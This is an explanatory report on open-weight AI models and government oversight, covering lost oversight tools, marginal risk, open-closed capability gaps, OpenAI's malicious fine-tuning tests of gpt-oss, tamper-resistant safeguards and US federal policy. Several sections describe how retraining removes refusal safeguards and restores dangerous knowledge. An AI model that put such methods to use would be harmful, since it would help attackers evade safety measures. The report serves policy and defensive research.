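# Open-weight AI models and government oversight of frontier developers

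## What open release gives away and what oversight depends on

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. Meta, OpenAI and Amazon have released open-weight models, as have the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The weights of a closed model stay with its developer, or with hosts the developer has chosen, and other people use the model through a service.

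Governments have started to oversee the companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The rules and proposals cover testing, safety plans, incident reports and, in some cases, the power to have a model corrected or taken off the market. Much of this works only if the developer can still control its model after release. A developer that has published the weights cannot control the copies other people hold, and many recent laws, bills and company policies are attempts to address this problem.

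### Weights, open source and access through a service

*The Open Source AI Definition* divides a model into three parts: the architecture, which is the plan of the calculation; the parameters, which include the weights; and the code that runs the two together. The definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well, which takes an enormous amount of computing for a frontier model. The result is a file that people can copy like any other. They can also train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, to change how it behaves at a small fraction of the original cost.

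Someone who uses Claude or GPT through a service never receives the file that contains the model's weights. The user's text goes to computers that the developer or its host controls, the model runs there, and the answer comes back. With an open-weight model, the file is public. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source also requires the developer to release the training code and information about the training data, so that others can study how the model was made and rebuild it. Few developers do this. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the data requirement. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, counts the research institute Ai2's OLMo models, which Lambert helped build, among the exceptions.

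Open weights usually come with a licence. Some licences allow nearly everything, while others add conditions, such as a separate agreement for large commercial hosts or a list of forbidden uses. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms, and that companies have largely ignored the ones requiring them to display a model's name. A developer can sue someone who breaks the licence, but the licence does not physically prevent them from running the model.

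Several writers object to dividing AI systems into open and closed. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) splits an AI system into eight components, from computing power and data to operating records and the people involved, and argues that each can be more or less open. It criticises policymakers for looking almost only at weights. The criticism seems right for competition and science, since a rival or a researcher may need the data more than the weights. But weights matter most for oversight, because they are the component that lets outsiders run the model without the developer's permission.

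### Which tools of oversight survive publication

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, lists what a developer loses when it releases a model openly. Monitoring, filters, bans and withdrawal of the model all depend on controlling access to it. Nobel and colleagues add patching, since a developer cannot update copies that have already spread. The table lists these alongside tools that depend less on access or not at all.

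| Tool of oversight | What it relies on | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Access to the finished model before others have it | Survives, but testers must also think about modified versions |
| Monitoring of use | Requests passing through the developer's machines | Lost, except on the developer's own service |
| Filters on requests and answers | The same | Lost, with the same exception |
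| Account bans | Users needing an account | Lost: a banned user can run a copy |
| Patches | The developer replacing the version in use | Weakened: the developer can publish a better version, but old copies keep working |
| Incident reports | Somebody noticing an incident and telling the developer | Weakened: the developer hears only what others choose to pass on |
| Withdrawal | The developer or its hosts holding every copy | Lost |

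Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one safeguard that remains when developers release its weights. But the access that lets a hospital adapt a model to its own records also lets others train it to stop refusing. AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights, and reports that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of recent open-weight models.

The losses are smaller in practice than the table suggests, at least for the largest models. Many of these need specialised hardware, so a lot of people use them through commercial hosts, which can monitor requests and close accounts just as a developer can. This helps with careless users but much less with determined ones, who can rent the hardware themselves or look for a host that does not monitor requests.

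Open release is also irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that there is no "kill switch" for a published model. If nobody knows yet how dangerous a model is, this is a limited reason to wait, because waiting keeps both options open. But waiting also disadvantages the people who would have used the model, and the argument does not establish when the waiting should end.

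### The argument that the two exclude each other

Put briefly, the apparent conflict runs as follows:

1. Oversight of a frontier model requires its developer to keep control of it for as long as people use it.
2. Publishing the weights ends the developer's control.
3. So nobody can both publish a frontier model and keep it under oversight.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to monitor frontier models and correct them after release. On Nobel and colleagues' reading, no developer of an open-weight frontier model could have met these requirements. A general licensing rule would have the same effect if officials required developers to keep control of their models as a condition of the licence. People who support such rules accept that they are incompatible with open release, and choose oversight. Others agree that the two are incompatible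 but would protect openness by exempting open-weight models from rules designed for closed ones.

Anyone who wants both open release and oversight has to reject or restrict a premise. Most reject the claim that oversight needs continuing control. If the important work is testing, it can happen before release, and the tests can include the most dangerous version of the model the developer can produce by fine-tuning, as OpenAI's did for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Laws that require a published safety plan are also compatible with open release if the plan covers what the developer does before it releases the model. The European Union's AI Act restricts the claim according to risk, giving developers of open-source models lighter duties unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Other officials accept that somebody must keep watching but don't think it has to be the developer.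 They think a government can monitor published models from outside, test them as they appear and warn the people who need to defend themselves.

Fewer people dispute that publishing a model's weights ends control over it. Licence terms are one attempt to keep some control by contract. Hedlin hopes for a technical solution, and wants the United States to lead in developing safeguards that users cannot easily strip out and in removing dangerous abilities from models before release. AISI's experience suggests that the safeguards in recent open-weight models fall far short of this standard.

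In a staged release, the developer keeps control of the model while it and others learn what the model can do, and then publishes the weights. Governments can use all their oversight tools until publication, but afterwards they have only those that still work when the weights are public.

Of the two premises, the one about continuing control is the more disputed. Whether it holds depends on how well pre-release tests predict what happens later, when users have better fine-tuning tools and have connected the model to software that did not exist during testing. A model weak enough to be harmless under any modification needs no further control, but such harmlessness is much harder to show for a model near the frontier.

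### The case for publishing weights

The evidence for the benefits of open weights is firmest on price. AISI paired models of similar cyber ability and compared their costs on tasks that both solved every time. A task that cost $15.17 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $6.12 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and one that cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' list prices, and users may pay different prices elsewhere. Because the models in each pair performed similarly, the lower cost does not simply reflect a weaker model. Attackers can make the same savings.

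Open weights bring competition along with lower prices, because they give buyers an alternative to closed models, though one that takes more work to use. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users, and its figures leave out large companies with direct contracts. In a developer survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. The survey also found that projects with open models reach production less often, by 12 percentage points, which Mozilla blames on the tools around the models.

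Some benefits of open weights come from having a copy of the model. A hospital or ministry can run it on its own machines without sending data to anyone. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists this in *AI openness* among the main reasons for governments and firms to want open weights. The provider cannot change or retire the user's copy. People can also adapt a model to needs that no large company serves. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori and a tool that diagnoses cassava disease on a phone without a signal.

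Researchers outside the developers also benefit. Some safety research requires looking inside a model as well as at its answers, and AISI says part of its own work depends on open weights. Lambert argues more broadly that open models are the foundation of education and scientific progress in the field. A closed developer could privately give selected researchers the same access, so the need for such research does not by itself justify making weights public. But without publication, the developer decides who may study the model.

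The last argument for open release is that if a handful of companies, or the governments that oversee them, control the only capable models, everyone else depends on their goodwill. Lambert asks how anyone can trust one group to govern the technology. This argument rests more on principle than on data, and it has limits. Nobel and colleagues point out that large technology companies can use openness to entrench their own position. Seven of the eight open-weight models in Mozilla's OpenRouter ranking were built in China, so a buyer who leaves the American companies may only be swapping one small group of suppliers for another. Publishing one model also doesn't protect users when it comes to later models, because the developer can keep those closed.

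Openness may help defenders, too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts most of the well-known open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that the same systems can fend off millions of other attacks. A critic in the article calls that overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

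### Marginal risk

People on both sides of these arguments often misunderstand each other because they measure risk from different starting points. Some count everything a harmful user could do with the new model, while others count only its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools, such as search engines, already make possible. The OECD recommends asking about marginal benefits in the same way.

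Suppose 100 untrained people try to break into a poorly protected office network. With search engines and existing models, 10 succeed. With a newly published model, 12 would. The new model may have been used in all 12 break-ins, but it adds only 2, so its marginal risk is 2 in 100. If the earlier tools had been worse and only 4 people could have succeeded with them, the same model would have a marginal risk of 8 in 100.

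So the answer depends heavily on the baseline, which is open to dispute. Suppose a closed model could also bring the number to 12, but its developer's filters and bans stop people from using it for this. For those 100 people, the number stays at 10 until the weights of an equal model are published, though one could argue that publication adds nothing because the ability already exists. The OECD's illustration refers to abilities that are widely *accessible* through closed systems, which is a stricter test than whether they exist somewhere. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) rely on this distinction in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* when they argue that an open-weight model with weak safeguards adds considerably to what attackers can do, while also helping defenders. They wrote for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with GLM-5.3's developer.

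Each release also raises the baseline for the next, a problem the OECD calls the "boiling frog" effect. In the example, if ten releases in a row each add 2 successes, the total rises from 10 to 30, although no single release looks serious. A regulator that looked only at marginal risk would have approved all ten. The OECD therefore advises using marginal risk within a broader assessment that also tracks the total.

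### How far open models trail closed ones

How much an open-weight release adds depends on how long closed models have had the same abilities and how soon another open-weight model would have had them anyway. The usual measure is the open-closed gap, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

In July 2026, AISI published an estimate of how far behind open-weight models are in cyber abilities. Barry published another in October for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI published an estimate for general ability in May, and the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) published one on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models* (2026) compares results on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests.

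| Estimate | What it covers | How it matches models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber: short tasks and simulated networks | Finds an older closed model with similar results | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber: an index of several benchmarks | Finds when the best closed models had the same score | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability: an index of many benchmarks | Finds the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better | 4 months on average |
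| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability: a different index | Finds the first public closed model with an equal or higher score | About 3 months; about 6 for the best American model |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | 17 benchmarks, taken one by one | Times how long open models take to cross the same score | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

Part of the spread comes from differences in what the tests demand. AISI gave GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, 70 short cyber tasks with five attempts at each, and the model did about as well as closed models from February. On a simulated company network, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. These results put it four to seven months behind closed models. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence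 because it has few such networks. Barry's figure, for the newer GLM-5.3, is at the top of that range.

The rule for declaring a match matters about as much. Index scores carry statistical error, and Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If it required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six on the same data.

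The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. The leading open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind because no better open-weight model had appeared, though neither model in the comparison had changed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same day. A gap measured on the day of a big release will look small, and an average over several months, such as Epoch AI's, will usually be larger.

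The general estimates may be too low. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to well-known public tests, which would explain why the LessWrong analysis finds a gap nearly twice as long on tests whose questions are private. Raschka and Epoch AI also both note that companies hold some models back, so the best public closed model may not be the best that exists. The LessWrong analysis mentions a possible error in the other direction, because testers often run open models through outside hosts and a badly configured host can lower the score.

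A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI put the same model's gap at four to seven months. These findings are compatible because two closed models had made unusually large advances in April 2026, and at that pace a few months makes a large difference. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances equally fast.

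The sources also disagree on the trend. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025. Epoch AI found that the general gap had widened slightly, from about three months to four, and the LessWrong analysis found that it has been growing since January 2025. Each finding may be true of what it measures. Closed models lead by less than a year in all of them, which limits what a developer or a government gains by keeping a given ability closed, particularly when companies in other countries release capable open-weight models such as Kimi K3. AISI treats the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to closed models can find and repair weaknesses before others have similar tools without the safeguards. Some proposals would use the gap to decide when a developer may publish.

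## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing a model at its worst before publishing it

In July 2025 OpenAI was days away from publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch to allow more safety tests. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led research at the company, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning retired (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

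On 5 August OpenAI released the model in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before then, it had also trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as its staff could make them, which it did not release.

### Building the worst version

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will retrain. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that developers had usually ignored this problem. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, retrained gpt-oss themselves, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

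Worst-case testing examines the most harmful version of a model that a capable attacker could make. If that version isn't dangerous enough to cause severe harm, weaker versions aren't either, and it doesn't matter whether the model's refusals hold. The result depends on which attacker the developer assumes. OpenAI assumed one with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It also assumed that this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch, since anyone who could would have little need for gpt-oss.

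OpenAI was unusual in stating these assumptions. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers routinely leave them implicit, and proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before testing, including money, prior knowledge and time. OpenAI's description covers money and skill but sets no time limit. This omission matters because people can keep retraining the model for years.

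The team retrained the model to stop it refusing requests and to raise its ability in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it expert material. For cybersecurity, they trained it on puzzles from hacking competitions. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also covers a model's ability to help improve AI itself, but the team left this out because gpt-oss was far below the danger level and a little more training was unlikely to make it reach that level.

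### The results and the decision to release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before release whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss to reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

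To answer them, the team compared its retrained models with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The biology comparison also included DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from China. Retraining cut the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. The table shows how the retrained models did on the main tests.

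| Test | What it measures | Human baseline | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline; the released model scored 0 because it refused |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% for experts' most common answers; 63% for a strong individual expert | Between the two |
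| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54%; 42% for the median expert | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in software | None measured | 3 points below o3 |
| Simulated networks | Carrying out a whole attack | None measured | 0% without help, as for every model tested |

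In biology, the retrained model was good at answering questions but worse at troubleshooting experiments. Wallace and colleagues found that it scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge but lower on their other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, contributed four more tests. On these, the model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

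Retraining barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The original model had not refused these tasks. It failed mostly because it managed its time and used tools poorly, and more practice on hacking puzzles did not fix this. Repeated attempts helped a little. The team estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. That many tries might be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably expose an attacker on a live system.

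OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained models did not reach the High level. On whether gpt-oss would advance open-weight models, the company found that at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

Other people soon removed the refusals too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared. OpenAI's test assumed this would happen, so the test's findings still stand, but the refusal training barely hinders anyone willing to look for a modified copy. The number of copies is little evidence of harm, and no evidence of whether anyone has made a more capable version than OpenAI did.

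### What the comparisons prove

OpenAI concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was below High because it was generally weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. This conclusion depends on the judgment about o3, which was a close one in biology. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The judgment therefore depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. One outside reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a signal no other test did, and added TroubleshootingBench as a second check.

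The team may also not have found the worst case. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Wallace described the aim as a rough "upper bound" on the possible harm, but according to the model card, the cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds, because better tools and methods could raise the scores. The budget was generous and the company used its own best training system, so few attackers could have done better at the time. But the training data were small and patchy, the tools were basic, and the team did not try adding back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

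The comparison with other open-weight models measures only marginal risk. It shows that an attacker who already has Kimi K2 gains little from gpt-oss, but not whether Kimi K2 was safe to publish. OpenAI did not retrain the rival models, so it probably overstated its own model's lead and therefore the added risk of publishing it.

At first OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the process, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. They did well enough to support the conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art, though gpt-oss itself had not changed. This is how a test of marginal risk is supposed to work, but it means that a developer with an uncomfortable result can sometimes get a better one by waiting for a competitor to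 release a stronger model first.

### How small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues share the OECD's worry about the "boiling frog" effect, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

Measurement error makes the steps harder to see. Some of OpenAI's test scores have a margin of error of several percentage points. Suppose each new model is 3 points better than the best public model, but the tests can't reliably detect a difference of less than 5. Each developer could honestly report no clear advance, so after five releases the total gain would be 15 points without anyone having reported an increase in risk.

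A fixed limit prevents this because it doesn't change when competitors publish models. OpenAI's High threshold could serve as one, so whether a model reaches High is the more important of the company's two questions for oversight. But the threshold protects the public only if other developers follow similar limits and OpenAI doesn't change it when a model gets close.

Risk can also build up in steps after a release. METR notes that OpenAI's assumptions did not cover a better-resourced group, such as a biology start-up, that retrains the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publishes the result. An attacker could then start with the retrained model and need much less money and skill than the attacker in OpenAI's test.

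In August 2025, OpenAI considered its best released models to be well below High in cybersecurity. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that a new closed model had reached Critical, the level above High. This means that, with suitable tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. An open-weight model with the same abilities would fail the 2025 test even without retraining. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued, and thought that safe releases would then need new methods, including ways to stop people retraining a model for certain tasks.

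### Safeguards that survive retraining

Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it keeps working when someone retrains the model. Most safeguards are not tamper-resistant. Developers usually add them at the end of training, after the model has learned the dangerous material, and the safeguards tend to suppress that knowledge without removing it. A few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can bring it back.

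In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AISI and Oxford tried to keep dangerous biology knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering its training data. A keyword list flagged documents that might concern dangerous biology, and a small language model then selected which of those to remove. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version removed every document the keyword list had flagged, between 8% and 10% of the total.

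They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models did about as well on general tests but had learned much less of the biology in question. When the team tried to teach the missing material, the filtered models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, or pieces of words, of relevant scientific text. This was more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not weaken the filter's effect, although it quickly undid one of the leading alternatives.

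The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run the first hundred steps could run thousands more at little cost. They think obtaining the data would be harder. The public research dataset they used, a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge, was part of a project that cost over $200,000.

The filter also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When the team gave a filtered model a scientific abstract relevant to a question, the model could use it to answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents. The models were also small, weak for their size and tested mainly with multiple-choice questions.

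OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. The company filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved some of the biology data, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about filtering in general. One likely explanation is that a model can still learn plenty from half the data on a subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it.

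*TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack and found that defences added late in training largely failed. It also found that researchers had tested their defences against different attacks and measured success in different ways, which made the defences hard to compare. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual words and fragments from training data, because removing a whole document for a few dangerous passages also discards useful text.

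The strongest new result comes from Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*. They filtered the training text and, at intervals during training, also adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They tested this on a model with 1 billion parameters, using ordinary medical knowledge as the unwanted subject. An attacker needed over 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. It is unknown whether this holds for models hundreds of times larger. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for hope, citing experiments where filtering had a greater effect on larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

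Even if the methods scale, they suit some dangers better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking ability would probably be hard to remove, because much of it is ordinary programming skill and persistence, which a developer could hardly take out without ruining the model for everyone else. This limitation is serious because closed models have most clearly become dangerous in cybersecurity.

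### The developer as its own judge

OpenAI let outsiders examine its method. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang together made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. The changes included new training data and a corrected virology test.

But the reviewers had a narrow job. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR had to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval under a nondisclosure agreement. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

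METR's main remaining complaint concerned the High threshold. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had set biology and chemistry thresholds in advance, but it would not say what they were or how it had chosen them. It also described its decisions as holistic, based on threat models and safeguards as well as scores. Using judgment is reasonable, since no single test captures the risk, but outsiders can check only that gpt-oss scored below o3, not whether it fell below OpenAI's thresholds. Özcan and colleagues call the approach a moving target, tied to internal frameworks. They also say it had no external oversight, which is fair if oversight means that someone outside the company could have stopped the release.

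According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models similar in ability to gpt-oss within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Several companies have said they filter harmful material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they knew the filtering had worked. The makers of two open biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, were more specific about leaving out data on certain viruses. According to the study of protein models, nobody had tested how well this kind of filtering still works after someone retrains a biological model.

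Drawing on this case, a regulator could set several requirements without forbidding open release. It could require developers to test a retrained version, state what skills, money and time they assume an attacker has, and disclose the danger threshold before they see the results. If publishing the threshold would help attackers, developers could disclose it only to the regulator. The regulator could also fix the date on which a developer chooses the models for comparison, and require an absolute limit in addition to the comparison.

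Checking the results would be harder. OpenAI's estimate was credible largely because the company used its own training system, which few outsiders can match. A smaller developer might not be able to afford a test on this scale. A government laboratory could do the retraining instead, but it would need the weights, computing power and skilled staff well before the planned release.

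## US federal policy from 2023 to 2025: monitoring open weights and controlling closed ones

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and governments use the number used in training as a rough measure of a model's size and power. Developers had to report how they protected the model's weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. The order did not require developers to get permission to train or publish a model.

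The order also commissioned a study of open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. NTIA received 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) uses the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model: one with at least tens of billions of parameters that is good at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The definition includes models that have safeguards and models that become dangerous only after someone makes an easy modification.

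President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty. By then NTIA had finished its study, and another part of the Commerce Department had relied on it.

### The options NTIA weighed

NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a chapter of the report, considers restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them.

The government could restrict open weights by forbidding developers to publish certain models, putting the weights under export control, or making developers widen access in stages. NTIA accepted that restrictions might keep dangerous biological models from people who would misuse them, and slow down rival countries that build on American weights. But restrictions would also hamper outside researchers, including those working on safety, and could drive investment abroad. The risks would remain if other countries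 kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for source code. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who co-wrote *Untangling AI Openness*, has argued that there is no general First Amendment right to publish them.

Alternatively, the government could leave developers alone, or support open models with subsidies and purchasing rules. NTIA thought this approach would burden companies least and could help small businesses and academics. Its main objection was that the government would be less able to understand the risks or prepare for them.

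NTIA recommended monitoring open-weight models, with the option of restricting some later. It acknowledged that monitoring would be expensive, and that demands for information could burden small companies and expose trade secrets.

In its *Recommendations*, NTIA argued against immediately restricting open weights. It did not have enough evidence about their marginal risk to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It added that a ban would make this evidence harder to collect, because people learn about these models by using and studying them.

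The point about collecting evidence is the weaker part of the case. Publishing a model does produce evidence, but if it shows the model is dangerous, nobody can recall the model. NTIA warned that proof of a danger might arrive only after someone had built or released a dangerous model, and it tried to avoid this by planning to learn from closed models first.

### Gathering evidence, evaluating it and acting

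NTIA wanted the government to arrange audits of the strongest closed models, and to require the audits where it had the authority. Closed models usually reach a new ability first, so the results would help predict what open-weight models would soon be able to do. For each risk, officials would keep a list of warning signs, a threshold for each sign and a set of possible responses.

They would then compare the evidence with the thresholds. They would also track the gap between open and closed models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway" because restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open-weight model. NTIA advised against judging models by size alone. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was too small to meet the executive order's definition, but on several tests it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which did meet it.

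If the marginal risks of a class of models came to substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, the government could require a licence before release, allow access only through a service, or order hosting platforms to keep the weights off their sites. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and reduce the risk in other ways, such as by restricting laboratory materials.

NTIA's report does not set a test score at which the government should act. The closest it comes is a hypothetical example in its *Appendix*, in which models are making it easier to build a weapon. Officials would ask how much training a person still needs with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. They could then consider restricting open weights and access to closed models, restricting the weapon's materials, and tightening security when customers fine-tune closed models through a service.

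| Where the materials come from | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
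| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

NTIA meant the grid to show how a decision might be made and left the real thresholds to specialists, but the grid still gives a fair idea of what evidence would have counted. Restricting models becomes an option when tests show that a model lets people without a doctorate do what previously took more expertise. It is the only option when a hobbyist could build the weapon and the materials are already heavily regulated, presumably because those regulations could not be tightened much further. Cyberattacks require no special materials, so officials would have one fewer way to respond and the grid would need changes.

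The plan also depended on deciding the thresholds and responses in advance. NTIA's study took nine months from the executive order to publication, longer than most of the 2026 estimates of the gap between open and closed models. If a government started a similar study when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, an open-weight model would probably catch up before the study was finished.

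### What became of the monitoring

NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Only part of the system it proposed now exists. In its report, NTIA relied on the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that planned to test leading models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, and it has continued to test models, including open-weight ones such as GLM-5.2.

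This provides some of the evidence NTIA wanted. But developers' duty to report their own test results ended when the executive order was revoked, and no agency appears to have published the warning signs, thresholds and planned responses. CAISI can report that an open-weight model is unusually capable, but there is no agreed point at which its findings would lead the government to act.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

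In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also put the weights of some AI models under export control for the first time.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that advanced models could help hostile governments and others develop weapons, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. Weights are hard to protect because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. BIS therefore required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. The threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. People abroad could still use the models through a service.

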